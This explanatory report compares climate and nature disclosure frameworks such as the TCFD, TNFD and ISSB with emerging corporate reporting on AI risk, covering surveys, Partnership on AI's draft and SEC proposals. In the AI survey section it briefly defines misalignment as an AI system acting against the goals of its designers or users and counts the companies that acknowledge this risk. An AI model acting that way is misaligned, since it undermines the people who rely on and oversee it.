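| Metrics and targets | b: greenhouse gas emissions | B: measures of dependencies and impacts |
| Metrics and targets | c: targets | C: targets |

The largest change, which appears throughout the table, is that the TNFD added dependencies (what a company needs from nature) and impacts (what it does to nature) to the TCFD's risks and opportunities. For example, a cement maker depends on groundwater to cool its equipment, and its quarry affects the wetland next door. The law firm Clifford Chance (2023) explains that the TNFD treats a company's risks as arising from its dependencies and impacts. If the quarry drains the wetland, the company could lose its permit. The TNFD therefore renamed the third pillar "risk and impact management", and companies have to explain how they identify the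 damage they cause as well as the threats they face.

The location item exists because damage to nature is local. A tonne of CO2 warms the planet by the same amount wherever a company emits it, but taking a million litres of water does far more harm in a desert than in a rainy valley. Companies should list their sites in "priority" places, meaning those where they have material nature-related issues or where nature is especially sensitive, for example because water is scarce or an ecosystem is declining quickly. Outsiders may find this the easiest of the fourteen items to check, since they can look at a named site on a map or in satellite images.

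The engagement item covers people who live near a company's sites and may rely on the same water or forest. They often know about damage before managers at head office do, and their opposition can stop a project. The TCFD's governance pillar dealt only with the board and management, so a company could meet its recommendations without mentioning anyone else.

The value chain item addresses companies whose effects on nature happen mostly on other people's land. A chocolate maker may own a few factories, while the farms that grow its cocoa cover a huge area. In climate reporting, companies can report the equivalent effects as a number, Scope 3 emissions. The TNFD had no equivalent number, so it asked companies to describe how they look for problems at their suppliers and customers.

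### The Locate, Evaluate, Assess, Prepare method

The TCFD could assume that companies knew how to estimate their emissions, because accounting rules for them already existed. Many companies had no idea where to begin with nature. The TNFD therefore wrote an assessment method called LEAP, which has four steps:

1. Locate the places where the company and its value chain meet nature.
2. Evaluate what the company depends on and what it affects in those places.
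3. Assess the risks and opportunities that follow.
4. Prepare to respond and to report.

The cement maker would compare the locations of its quarries and kilns with data on water stress and protected areas. If it found one site in a wet region and another in a dry one, it would measure how much water each site uses, identify who else relies on the source, and estimate what a drought or a tighter permit would cost. It would then decide what to change, set targets and choose what to publish.

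Starting with location prevents a mistake that company-wide totals would hide. Suppose the two sites use these amounts of water, in thousands of cubic metres a year.

| Site | Last year | This year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet region | 500 | 400 | −20% |
| Dry region | 100 | 150 | +50% |
| Total | 600 | 550 | −8% |

A company could truthfully report an 8% cut in its total water use even if it had increased its use by half where water is scarce. A fall in its total greenhouse gas emissions, by contrast, is an improvement regardless of where it emits them.

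Soil, forests and fish stocks each need their own measures too, and no standard method converts a hectare of lost forest into cubic metres of water. LEAP gives companies a common procedure, so readers can see how a company reached its conclusions, but two companies could follow the same steps and publish results that nobody can compare.

The TNFD's 2023 recommendations left a placeholder for measuring the state of nature itself, rather than the pressures that companies put on it. Nature Positive's *Landmark State of Nature Indicators and Metrics launched* describes the four core indicators that filled it three years later: the extent of ecosystems, their condition, the extinction risk of species and the size of species' populations. More than 500 experts and practitioners spent two years narrowing over 600 existing metrics to these four. They tested the indicators with 29 companies at more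 than 50 sites, and the TNFD has adopted them.

Nature Positive blames the large number of earlier metrics for "confusion, inconsistency and inaction". It had an interest in saying so because it was launching a replacement, but with 600 metrics available, a company could easily have picked the ones that made it look good. Having only four indicators should make that harder. They still don't combine into one figure, so a company that improves on two and worsens on the other two will have no agreed overall result.

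### How many companies report on nature

Voluntary support for the TNFD's recommendations has grown steadily. The number of "adopters", organisations that have publicly committed to reporting in line with the recommendations, rose from 320 in January 2024 to 620 by July 2025 (TNFD, 2025) and over 830 by October 2026 (Holder, 2026).

The number of organisations reporting has grown faster than the number committing to report. In September 2026 the TNFD said that more than 1,000 organisations had published disclosures, twice as many as a year earlier (Sustainability Online, *TNFD reporting doubles to more than 1,000 organisations*, 2026). It had 802 adopters at the time, so at least about 200 organisations had reported without making the commitment. But BusinessGreen's *TNFD* (2026) describes the thousand as having published "some level" of disclosure, which could be very little.

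How common nature reporting looks depends heavily on who is counting.

| Who counted | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| G&A Institute, a consultancy | Reporting companies in the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies, that applied the TNFD | 1% |
| Neural Alpha, for the TNFD | About 7,000 companies, looking for deliberate use of the TNFD's items | 8% |
| A South Korean study | Companies in the KOSPI share index that disclose their dependence and impact on nature | About 10% |
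| EY, an accounting firm | 435 companies worldwide that report against the TNFD "to some degree" | 91–94%, depending on region |

The American figure comes from *TNFD Releases Inaugural Status Report* (Morrison, 2025) and the Korean one from *Only one in 10 South Korean listed firms discloses nature-related risks* (Eco-Business). The 8% is based on the 542 companies that Neural Alpha's software identified. EY (2025) found 91% even in the Americas, which is hard to reconcile with 1% of large US companies unless the two figures measure different things. EY probably gave credit for any matching content, such as a water-use figure that a company had published for years. The G&A Institute's figure seems closer to a count of companies that knowingly used the TNFD.

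Companies that disclose at least one of the TNFD's 14 items tend to disclose many. The TNFD's 2025 status report put the average at 8.7. The report drew on a survey, CDP data and Neural Alpha's software. Depending on the source, 75–87% of these companies disclosed at least five items, 48–59% at least ten and 11–36% all fourteen.

These rates look much better than those for climate, where the IFRS Foundation found that about 3% of the companies that disclosed anything disclosed all eleven items. But almost all the companies reporting on nature volunteered, while the climate sample included many with little interest in the subject. The 2026 average fell slightly, probably because newcomers start with fewer items, but it stayed above eight.

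The TNFD warned that its 2025 report was not a review of quality, and the studies that looked at content are less encouraging. Most of the Korean companies that reported gave little measurable information. EY found that 3% of companies had published goals to have a net positive effect on nature, though many of the others may have more modest targets. Still, the pattern resembles the one in climate reporting.

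### Scenarios without a 2°C

The TNFD kept the resilience item but had no counterpart to the 2°C scenario. The global biodiversity goals that governments agreed on in 2022 cover many different things and do not reduce to one number a company could test itself against. Under the TNFD's guidance, companies therefore write narrative scenarios around two uncertainties: how badly ecosystems deteriorate, and how far governments, markets and the public act together to protect them.

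The cement maker might describe two futures in which rivers dry up, one where regulators respond with strict water permits and another where nobody responds. This would help its managers think about both dangers. But as with climate narratives, an investor would find it hard to compare these scenarios with another company's.

Public nature scenarios are also less developed than those for climate. The NGFS, a network of central banks, published recommendations on nature scenarios in December 2023 and was still developing scenarios for its members in September 2025. Companies would still have to adapt these to individual sites, since a drought that closes one quarry may not affect another. Few companies disclosed climate resilience even with far better models and data, so probably few have produced a useful analysis for nature.

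### What the ISSB decided about nature

The ISSB is now incorporating the TNFD's recommendations into its standards, as it did with the TCFD's, though in a weaker form. In November 2025 it decided to write disclosure requirements on nature that draw on the TNFD's framework. It then skipped the usual discussion paper because it thought it already understood the problem well enough, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Update on ISSB technical activities* (2026).

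AASB's *Sustainability Reporting Horizon Scanning* (2026), a paper by staff of Australia's accounting standard-setter, lists the decisions that followed. All three of the TNFD's additions survived in some form:

- **Location:** the ISSB will give guidance on when a company should report on particular places. It also wants companies to disclose how much of their business is exposed to nature-related risks, with some relief for those that would struggle to work this out.
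- **Engagement:** companies will get requirements and guidance on reporting how they deal with Indigenous Peoples, local communities and other affected people.
- **Value chain:** IFRS S1 already covers risks in a company's value chain, and the nature requirements build on it.

The ISSB also decided in May 2026 to require scenario analysis for resilience to nature risks, as IFRS S2 does for climate. It decided to stress that this analysis depends on the location and the asset. Companies may find LEAP relevant but are not required to use it.

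However, these requirements will sit in an IFRS Practice Statement, which companies do not have to use to comply with the ISSB's standards. Individual countries can make it compulsory, and the ISSB has not ruled out a full standard later. The IFRS Foundation (2026) explained that the ISSB chose this form to avoid disrupting countries that are still adopting IFRS S1 and S2. The concern is reasonable. According to Eco-Business' *Half of Asia-Pacific's top firms see nature as a business issue*, Singapore and South Korea have both delayed their climate rules because companies were not ready.

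According to BDO's *The ISSB signals the potential future for nature-related disclosures*, ISSB chair Emmanuel Faber has stressed that IFRS S1 already requires companies to disclose material information about nature. That is true, but when a company decides for itself what is material and has no compulsory list of items to report, it can easily disclose nothing.

In November 2026, after the ISSB had published its proposals, ICAEW's *Two weeks to feedback on ISSB plans to improve nature disclosures* (2026) asked British accountants for their views by 18 December. The consultation also covers whether a Practice Statement is the right form. The TNFD is no longer starting new technical guidance and expects to end its technical work once the ISSB finishes, probably in 2027.

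### The draft on inequality and social issues

The TISFD has gone through the early stages of the same process. ESG Today's *TISFD Launches Proposed Framework for Reporting on Human Rights, Social Impact* describes a draft framework that follows the structure of the TCFD and TNFD and covers human rights, labour rights, wellbeing and inequality. Companies would report how they affect their own workers, their suppliers' workers, their customers and surrounding communities. As under the TNFD, they would disclose impacts and dependencies as well as risks and opportunities, and describe how they engage with affected people.

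The TISFD consulted on the draft until 31 July 2026 and plans a final version for late 2027. It listed the parts that need the most work, including guidance on identifying and assessing issues, scenario analysis, and metrics and targets. The TNFD had trouble with largely the same parts. The ISSB has its own research project on companies' workforces, which its staff say needs more groundwork than nature did because there is no widely used framework to draw on.

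The experience of both taskforces suggests that a disclosure structure can be adapted to a new subject long before its content can. The items on board oversight, management's role and overall risk management needed little more than a change of subject, because they describe the company. The taskforces had to write anew anything that depends on facts about the subject, including what to measure, where to look, whom to ask and which scenarios to test. For nature, the recommendations took two years and a short list of shared metrics took another three, even though scientists had been measuring nature for much longer.

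Without a common metric, companies still published reports, and organisations counted how many items each report covered. Those counts are easy to produce and look like progress, but they can rise for years while no one can tell whether one company does more harm than another. People who reuse the structure would therefore do well to start with the metrics.

### Whether the structure only protects the company

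Environmental campaigners have objected that a disclosure structure built for investors still reflects investors' priorities when it is applied to nature. A company that destroys a forest without losing money could decide that the damage is immaterial to its investors and leave it out of its report. The TCFD accepted that companies could omit damage to the climate for the same reason.

The TNFD replies that its items work for both kinds of report. IAS Plus' *TNFD recommendations on nature-related issues published* (2023) notes that the recommendations are consistent with the ISSB's standards and with those of the Global Reporting Initiative, which cover a company's effects on the world. The TNFD tells companies to use their regulator's definition of materiality. If there is none, they should use the ISSB's as a minimum and can add information on their wider impacts.

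This answers only part of the objection. The TNFD asks about impacts, which the TCFD mostly did not, but a company can choose the narrower definition and still say it follows the recommendations. The ISSB's version will cover only nature-related risks and opportunities that could reasonably be expected to affect the company's prospects. Much of the TNFD's wider scope will therefore probably be lost in the version regulators are most likely to adopt.

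The TISFD's draft asks for "system-relevant information" as well as material information. This is information about harms that cost the company little but add to risks across the whole economy. Suppose a lender earns $10m from loans that its customers cannot afford, and their defaults and reduced spending cost other companies $50m. The lender's shareholders gain, but a pension fund that owned all of these companies would lose $40m overall. The fund would want to know about the loans, even though the lender had no financial reason to report them.

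This gives investors a selfish reason to ask about harm to others, which might persuade some who would ignore a moral one. This approach would still miss harm to people that never affects shareholders, unless the company also reported on its impacts. It also works only if someone can estimate the $50m, and the TISFD says that the links between companies' impacts and system-level risks are among the parts of its draft that need more work.

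## Surveys of what large companies say about AI risk

No general standard yet tells companies which AI risks to report or where to report them, so researchers have had to search through whatever companies publish. Their counts are starting to resemble those for climate disclosures. Many companies now mention AI as a risk, but few explain what could go wrong or what they are doing about it, and several of the dangers that worry experts most are hardly ever mentioned.

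### How MIT researchers counted AI risks

The most detailed count comes from MIT FutureTech, a research group. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) estimates which AI risks the world's 1,000 largest listed companies acknowledge in public. The sample includes the 100 largest by market value in December 2025 and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. Each randomly chosen company counts nine times as much in the estimates for the full 1,000, because it represents nine companies.

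The researchers searched the companies' websites, collected an annual report from every company, and had AI agents look for documents they had missed. They also emailed companies to ask for corrections, but only 16 replied. They ended up with 539 documents, including annual reports, sustainability reports and AI policies.

They compared these documents with a list of 24 AI risks that MIT had compiled from 74 earlier lists. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk exists or is relevant, even if it didn't say how it would respond. This test is easy to pass, like the one-paragraph test that the TCFD's software applied.

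A keyword search found 7,085 passages, and GPT-5.2 was used to classify whether each one acknowledged an AI risk and, if so, which. On a random sample of 500 passages, the model agreed with human coders somewhat better than the coders agreed with each other. A person then made the final decision for every company and every risk, checking the original documents where necessary. This is a stronger check than the climate counts had, although a reviewer who starts from the model's labels will catch false alarms more easily than omissions.

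### What the largest companies left out

Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, plus or minus eight percentage points. The table shows ten of the risks. The last column comes from a companion survey of 272 AI risk experts, who assumed that nobody would take extra precautions.

| Risk | 100 largest companies | 1,000 largest (estimate) | Experts' estimate of the chance of severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 |
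|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 19% | 39% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16% | 50% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | 11% | 36% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 12% | 44% |
| Devaluation of human creativity | 25% | 11% | 37% |
| False information | 16% | 9% | 52% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 0.4% | 54% |
| Misalignment | 2% | 0.2% | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics | 0% | 0.9% | 53% |
| Power centralization | 0% | 0% | 50% |

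"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities that could cause mass harm, such as developing weapons or self-replicating. Misalignment means that an AI system acts against the goals or values of the people who design or use it. "Competitive dynamics" refers to developers or governments competing at the expense of safety. "Power centralization" refers to advanced AI concentrating power among those who control it.

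Across all the risks with expert ratings, the number of companies that acknowledged a risk had no clear relationship to how severe experts thought it was. Companies were more likely to acknowledge a risk if experts considered their sector more vulnerable to it, but even companies in "extremely vulnerable" sectors failed to do so 77% of the time.

Some of the higher figures reflect companies' concern for themselves more than for anyone else. The 25% counted as acknowledging the devaluation of human creativity include Apple, Disney and Qualcomm, whose statements are about copyright and other intellectual property. These are real risks, but a reader who saw only the percentage might think a quarter of the companies had written about the future of artists.

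### Misalignment and the 13 developers

Saeri and colleagues identified 13 developers of general-purpose AI among the 100 largest companies. Eleven of them acknowledged the risk of discrimination, and two, Alphabet and IBM, acknowledged the risk of misalignment. The experts, however, rated these developers' responsibility for addressing the risk slightly higher for misalignment (4.9 out of 5) than for discrimination (4.6).

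However, the 15% is weak evidence about frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic are missing because neither had publicly traded shares when the researchers drew the sample. General-purpose AI is the main AI role of only three of the 13 companies (Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba), and the others include Samsung, China Mobile and the chip maker AMD. The sample is also so small that one more acknowledgement would have raised the rate by eight percentage points.

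The researchers also excluded system cards, because these describe individual models rather than companies. They included safety frameworks, and the examples they quote for dangerous capabilities come from Google's and Amazon's frameworks. All four companies that acknowledged dangerous capabilities were among the 13 developers. This suggests that companies disclose the most severe risks mainly in specialist documents, which most companies do not write.

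### Safeguards without risks

Of the 100 largest companies, 68 acknowledged at least one of 24 AI risks, and 71 reported at least one step to reduce AI risk. At least three companies therefore reported such a step without acknowledging any of the 24 risks.

Saeri and colleagues planned to match each safeguard to the risk it addressed, but gave up because companies almost never provided enough detail. If a bank says only that it has an AI ethics committee, a reader can't tell whether the committee deals with biased lending, leaks of customer data or neither. This finding is plausible but less firm than the ones about risks, because the researchers gave no figure for how often companies made the link and were working with a draft list of safeguards on which even human coders often disagreed.

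### What annual reports and other documents add

American companies must describe their most significant risks in an annual filing called a 10-K. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 30,000 of these filings for AI terms. The share of companies that mentioned AI in the risk section rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. More than a quarter of all companies mentioned it there but not in the description of their business.

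The researchers then read the AI risk statements of 50 companies: the ten largest technology companies, 20 chosen at random, and 20 chosen at random from those that had just begun to mention AI as a risk. On average, a filing had 11 sentences on legal risks, eight on competition and five on harms to society. None of the 50 mentioned dangerous capabilities or job losses caused by AI. The technology companies often blamed harm to society on other people's misuse of AI and said little about their own part in it.

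*The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) found the same growth in British annual reports and gives a better idea of the quality of disclosure. It used a language model to classify 9,821 reports. In 2025, 41.2% mentioned AI risk, but the model rated only 4.3% as substantive, meaning that they explained how the harm could happen and gave concrete controls, systems or targets. That figure is probably a little low, because each report got the rating that most of its passages had, so one substantive passage among several vague ones did not count. The number of mentions has risen sharply since 2023, but the substantive share of the reports that mentioned AI risk has stayed at about 10%.

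*Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (Allison-Hope, Beech and Bell, 2025) reviews more than 200 reports and policies from 25 technology companies and 25 other companies. It was written for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups. Of the 50 companies, 84% mentioned legal or compliance risk and 64% mentioned bias, but only 6% mentioned effects on national or global security. While 28% described how they consulted outsiders about AI, only 10% reported what those outsiders had said. Almost none of the disclosures about effects on people and society included numbers. The reviewers chose the companies for variety and gave them the benefit of the doubt in borderline cases, so these percentages are a poor guide to what a typical company discloses.

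### Where the studies agree

The headline figures seem inconsistent because they measure different things. Most of the 24 risks on MIT's list are harms to people or society, and the list has no obvious place for a company's legal costs or loss of market share, the AI risks that 10-K filings discuss most. A retailer that warned investors about AI-powered competitors could count as disclosing AI risk in the American study but as acknowledging none in MIT's. The 62% is therefore better read as the share of companies that acknowledged none of these 24 risks than as the share that said nothing about AI risk.

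Survey findings also depend on which documents are read. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no mention of AI's environmental harm in the 10-K filings they read closely, whereas Allison-Hope and colleagues found that 30% of companies mentioned it, usually in sustainability reports. Reading only the financial filings would give the false impression that companies never discuss the subject.

Despite these differences, MIT's study, the 10-K study and Partnership on AI's review all found that technology companies disclose more than others, and that companies mention bias, privacy and cyberattacks far more often than the most extreme dangers. All three also found that companies say little about how they would reduce a particular risk. Because the researchers used different samples and methods, this agreement is more convincing than any single percentage they reported.

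None of these surveys can measure how well a company manages AI risk, because they examined only what companies chose to publish. A company might manage a risk carefully without disclosing it, or describe safeguards that it barely uses. Annual reports are also a poor guide to past AI incidents. Jaworski and Sutton found that only four of 9,821 reports described an actual incident caused by AI.

### Is this where climate disclosure was before the TCFD?

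Saeri and colleagues argue that AI disclosure today resembles climate disclosure before the TCFD. In their account, researchers first measured what companies were saying about climate, the TCFD then provided a common framework, and governments later made reporting compulsory, which changed how companies behaved. They see their study as the first of these steps for AI.

AI disclosure is voluntary, scattered and hard to compare, as climate disclosure was, but the evidence for the sequence is much weaker. *Automated Identification of Climate Risk Disclosures in Annual Corporate Reports* (Friederich, Kaack and colleagues, 2021), which is cited for the first step, used a language model to look for climate risks in 20 years of reports from 337 European companies. It came out four years after the TCFD's recommendations, so it can't have helped to shape them. It found that mentions of climate risk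 began to rise sharply around 2015. Friederich and colleagues thought public policy had probably contributed, but said more research was needed to establish this.

The second step is well supported because IFRS S2 absorbed the TCFD's items. But the evidence that companies changed their behaviour comes from the British emissions rule, which predates the TCFD and required companies to report a quantity they could already measure. The history of climate reporting therefore doesn't show that measuring what companies say about AI risk and then agreeing on a framework will change their behaviour.

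### The three-tier proposal

Saeri and colleagues propose that companies report on a standard set of risks, in three tiers:

1. All large companies would report on a few widely shared risks, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks.
2. Companies would add the risks to which their sector is vulnerable, such as fraud for financial firms.
3. Companies would add the risks that their role in AI makes them responsible for. For example, those that deploy AI would report on the risks of AI agents interacting with each other.

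Companies would also have to say which safeguard addresses which risk. The proposal borrows from climate reporting, where IFRS S2 refers companies to guidance for their own industry and the three emissions scopes separate direct emissions from indirect ones. Its main advantage is that companies could no longer report only on subjects they are comfortable with. For example, a developer of general-purpose AI would presumably have to say something about misalignment.

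The third tier needs a cut-off, which the proposal does not set. The expert survey rated how responsible each type of company is for 23 of the risks, and it makes a large difference whether the cut-off is set at "high" or above that, at "primary".

| Role | Risks to report if the cut-off is "high" | Risks to report if the cut-off is "primary" |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of general-purpose AI | 23 | 15 |
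| Developer of specialised AI | 21 | 6 |
| Provider of AI infrastructure | 6 | 1 |
| Deployer of AI | 23 | 2 |

Of the 100 largest companies, 96 deploy AI. With the lower cut-off, nearly all of them would have to report on every rated risk, which would defeat the purpose of having tiers. With the higher cut-off, developers of general-purpose AI would still have to report on misalignment and dangerous capabilities, but none of the four groups would have to report on power centralization, which the experts considered one of the most severe risks.

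Companies could also fill a required list with empty statements. The British reports show how easily companies can name an AI risk without explaining it, and a rule that required only acknowledgement would probably produce more disclosures like these. Requiring companies to match safeguards to risks would make vague answers easier to spot.

In the TCFD's terms, the proposal covers the list of risks (strategy a) and how the company manages them (risk management b). It has no equivalent of the resilience disclosure, so a company could complete all three tiers without considering what it would do if AI abilities advanced much faster than it expected. None of these surveys checked whether any company had published an analysis of that scenario.

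## Proposals to apply the four pillars to AI

The closest adaptation of the TCFD's structure to AI is Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft that the nonprofit published in July for companies to test. It keeps the TCFD's four headings and adds questions about harm to people, but it omits the resilience disclosure, so it is weakest on AI's uncertain future, which is what makes AI hard to report on. Other proposals borrow less from the TCFD, including two that would add AI disclosures to the ordinary filings of American listed companies, which a regulator already polices.

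### Ten items for AI

The draft covers companies in any industry that develop, sell or use AI. Partnership on AI's *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI*, a post introducing the draft, argues that companies need guidance on applying existing reporting standards rather than another standard. The existing ones include IFRS S1, the EU's standards and those of the Global Reporting Initiative, none of which has a section on AI. The table shortens the draft's ten items and matches them to the TCFD's.

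| Heading | What the company should report | Nearest TCFD item |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | How the board oversees AI | Governance a |
| Governance | What management does to assess, manage and oversee it | Governance b |
| Strategy | AI risks and opportunities, and their effects on strategy, business model and finances | Strategy a and b |
| Strategy | Effects of its AI strategy on people, society and the environment | None |
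| Strategy | What stakeholders think about its AI | None |
| Impact, risk and opportunity management | How it identifies and ranks AI issues, and how this fits into overall risk management | Risk management a and c |
| Impact, risk and opportunity management | Its policies, actions and resources for managing them | Risk management b |
| Metrics and targets | How it tracks whether its approach works | None |
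| Metrics and targets | The measures it uses | Metrics and targets a |
| Metrics and targets | Its goals and targets | Metrics and targets c |

Three of the items are new. Under the first, companies would disclose their effects on workers, human rights and the environment, much as the nature taskforce recommended. Under the second, they would report the main results of consulting stakeholders, which few companies now publish. The third, on effectiveness, covers more than progress against targets. A bank could meet its target for training staff in responsible AI while its lending model still treated some applicants unfairly, and under this item the bank would explain how it would find out.

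Some of the suggested questions would be hard to answer with boilerplate, such as what percentage of revenue comes from high-risk uses like policing or hiring, which thresholds bring a problem to the board's attention, and whether executives face penalties when the company breaches its AI commitments. But the questions are only prompts, and a company can choose to answer the easier ones.

Partnership on AI also treats materiality differently. The TCFD wanted every company to answer its governance and risk management items, whereas Partnership on AI's draft tells companies to leave out anything immaterial and warns that readers are unlikely to care about long descriptions of internal structures. This is a sensible response to climate reports full of committees and procedures, but it also means that a company can decide AI is immaterial to it and report nothing. The draft lets companies use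 a definition of materiality that covers harm to others, but they follow whichever definition their regulator or reporting standard uses.

The draft does not require companies to follow the four-part structure, although according to the draft, investors have found it useful for subjects that are ambiguous and difficult to measure. Making the structure optional makes the draft easier to combine with existing reports, but it also means that people will have more trouble checking which items a company skipped.

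### No scenarios and few numbers

Two of the TCFD's eleven items have no counterpart in the draft: emissions, the item with the best evidence behind it, and resilience.

The first omission is hard to avoid, because AI risk has no equivalent of the tonne of CO2. The draft says that AI metrics are at an early stage and that many AI matters "are not suited to numeric measurement". It suggests measures such as revenue from AI, incidents, audit results and changes in the number of jobs, but doesn't define them. One company might count every customer complaint as an incident, while another counts only cases in which a regulator intervenes. Demanding numbers too early could produce meaningless figures, but without shared measures the reports will be as hard to compare as nature-related reports.

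The draft also lacks scenario analysis, in which a company describes a possible future and tests its strategy against it. This second omission is easier to fix than the first and probably more serious. The draft does include questions about the short, medium and long term and about how durable a company's advantages are "given the pace of change", as well as an instruction to pay attention to unknown risks.

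A software firm that sells tools for checking other companies' code could list rapid progress in AI as a long-term risk, explain that its board discusses the subject every quarter, and report how much it spends on AI. With a few paragraphs on stakeholders and targets, it would have covered all ten items. An investor still wouldn't know whether the firm expects to lose 5% or 80% of its revenue if AI agents learn to do the same work, or how it would respond. And because the firm would not have stated its assumptions, no one could check in three years which of them had failed.

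Companies that also apply IFRS S1 would still face its general requirement to assess resilience to sustainability-related risks, but the draft offers no guidance on doing this for AI. The draft is open to comment, so Partnership on AI could still add an item.

### Earlier borrowings from sustainability reporting

An older proposal, *AI-Related Risk* (Witzel and Bhargava, 2023), did include a question about a company's resilience, or its capacity to adjust to the uncertainties that AI risks create. The paper, written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, lists example questions about AI under each of the four headings in the ISSB's draft of IFRS S1. Another question is how the company defines short, medium and long term. The TCFD had left those definitions to each company, without much success.

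Witzel and Bhargava thought AI governance had too many statements of principle and too little practice. They saw the TCFD as a model because it asked companies how they oversee and manage a risk as well as how large it is. They wanted each report to begin with the company's role in AI, such as developing models for others or buying them for its own use. Companies that use only low-risk AI would face lighter requirements. They also distinguished the company from its individual uses of AI. A manufacturer might have a sound overall policy but a poor system for screening job applicants, and a report on the policy alone would not reveal the problem with the system.

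The paper's scope limits its value for frontier developers. It covers only harm to a company's finances and only "narrow" AI, meaning systems for particular kinds of task. Witzel and Bhargava argued that nothing about the AI of the time should let it escape human control. Their main example of a material AI risk was the day in February 2023 when Google's shares fell 9% after its chatbot made a factual error. The resilience question is therefore whether a business would survive setbacks with AI, and the paper suggests no scenarios for answering it. Both authors worked with a company that sells AI governance services, so they had a commercial interest in companies doing more AI governance.

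A broader case for disclosure comes from Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*. They argue that insurers, auditors, large customers and investors could all push AI companies towards safety, by charging more for risky products or refusing to buy them, but that all four need standardised information first. They describe how an investor might value an AI project:

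value = expected return − λ × spread of possible returns

The spread is the standard deviation, and λ measures how much the investor dislikes risk. Poor information distorts λ:

λ = λ₀ × e^(s × I)

Here λ₀ is the investor's λ when fully informed, I is how much less the investor knows than the company, and s is positive if ignorance makes the investor more cautious and negative if it makes the investor reckless. For example, suppose a project has an expected return of $100m and a spread of $40m, and λ₀ is 0.5.

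| | λ | Value to the investor |
|---|---|---|
| Fully informed (I = 0) | 0.50 | $80m |
| Poorly informed and cautious (I = 1, s = 0.5) | 0.82 | $67m |
| Poorly informed and reckless (I = 1, s = −0.5) | 0.30 | $88m |

Better disclosure would bring the second and third figures back towards $80m. It could therefore raise or reduce investment in AI, depending on which mistake investors are making. The formula only illustrates the argument, since nobody has measured I or s for AI companies. The paper acknowledges that the formula also leaves out harm to other people unless someone includes that harm in the expected return.

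The paper's more practical contribution is a list of seven subjects that companies could report on in a standard way, from the sources of their training data to the scale and results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Under one proposal, developers would disclose each quarter how much they spend on computing power for each stage of training, for safety work and for running their models. Companies can measure this spending, as they can emissions. But they would need an agreed definition of "safety work" to prevent developers from including ordinary product testing, and the amount spent would not show whether the work succeeded.

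Moreira Tomei and colleagues also sort AI risks into the categories of existing frameworks, including American financial filings, CDP's questionnaire and the rules of nuclear regulators. They suggest that reports on financial stability include stress-testing scenarios for AI-driven trading, which is closer to the TCFD's scenario analysis than anything in Partnership on AI's draft. They don't say how to build the scenarios. Their approach would spare companies a new report, but it would scatter information about the same model across several documents with different readers.

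### Putting AI into American financial filings

The more modest of the two American proposals comes from the Investor Advisory Committee, which advises the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025) record that 14 members voted for it, two voted against and two abstained.

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee wanted the SEC to require listed companies to define what they mean by "artificial intelligence", disclose how, if at all, the board oversees its use, and report separately on AI's material effects on their internal operations and on their customers. According to the committee's draft, quoted by Ervine (2025) in *SEC Investor Advisory Committee*, these disclosures can fit into existing sections of company filings.

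The committee based its case on how little investors can currently learn. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), reports that the committee cited figures showing that 60% of S&P 500 companies see AI as a material risk, while 15% disclose anything about board oversight of it. Adding a short list of requests to a document that companies must already file would be cheap and, unlike a voluntary framework, would let the SEC penalise false answers.

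The SEC's leaders were unenthusiastic. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, said existing rules require companies to disclose whatever is material about AI, and warned against writing new requirements for every "new thing". Commissioner Hester Peirce asked why companies that use AI differently should have to report on it in the same way. She also worried that asking about board oversight could lead companies to set up a "superfluous" oversight function, according to The D&O Diary, a blog on the liability of company directors. Experience with climate disclosure gives her some support, since there is no good evidence that describing governance improves it.

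Atkins's argument is less convincing, because existing rules can punish a company for misleading investors but don't make companies' reports comparable. They are enforced, however. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) reports that two investment advisers paid $400,000 in 2024 to settle charges over claims about their own use of AI. Prentice's *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures* (2026) reported in October that the SEC was examining what AI companies tell investors, amid worries about a bubble. The committee's recommendation had still not become a rule.

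The recommendation is also narrow. The D&O Diary points out that it covers the effects of AI without expressly mentioning the risks, and applies only to a company's own use of AI. Investors have sued Reddit, alleging that it played down the effect of Google's AI on its business. A company could answer all three of the committee's requests without mentioning that kind of threat.

The other proposal, *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025), models its AI requirements on the SEC's rules on cyberattacks. Since 2023, those rules have required listed companies to report a material cyberattack within four business days on Form 8-K, which companies use to announce important events, and to describe each year how they manage such risks. Under the proposal, a company would promptly report AI events such as a model mispricing loans or a supplier cutting off a model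 that the company's product depends on. Its annual filing would cover who oversees AI, how the company tests and monitors its systems, which suppliers it relies on, and what it plans to do when something fails.

To show that such events rarely reach investors now, Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 Form 8-K filings from November 2022 to September 2025 that mentioned AI. They used a language model to judge the tone of those with enough text, and about two-thirds of these were positive. Most of the filings concerned deals and financial results, and few mentioned safety. This shows that companies use the form mainly for good news about AI, but not how many failures they left out, because nobody has a list of the failures serious enough to report.

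Unlike most of what the TCFD asked for, an incident report concerns something that has already happened, so customers, journalists and courts can often check it. Strauss and colleagues also want companies to attach machine-readable labels to their answers, so that researchers could find each answer directly, without error-prone software like the TCFD's.

They believe the cyberattack rules have worked, since companies now report attacks sooner and in a more comparable form and appear to spend more on security. They partly credit strong enforcement, so new AI items might achieve less if the SEC did not pursue companies that ignored them.

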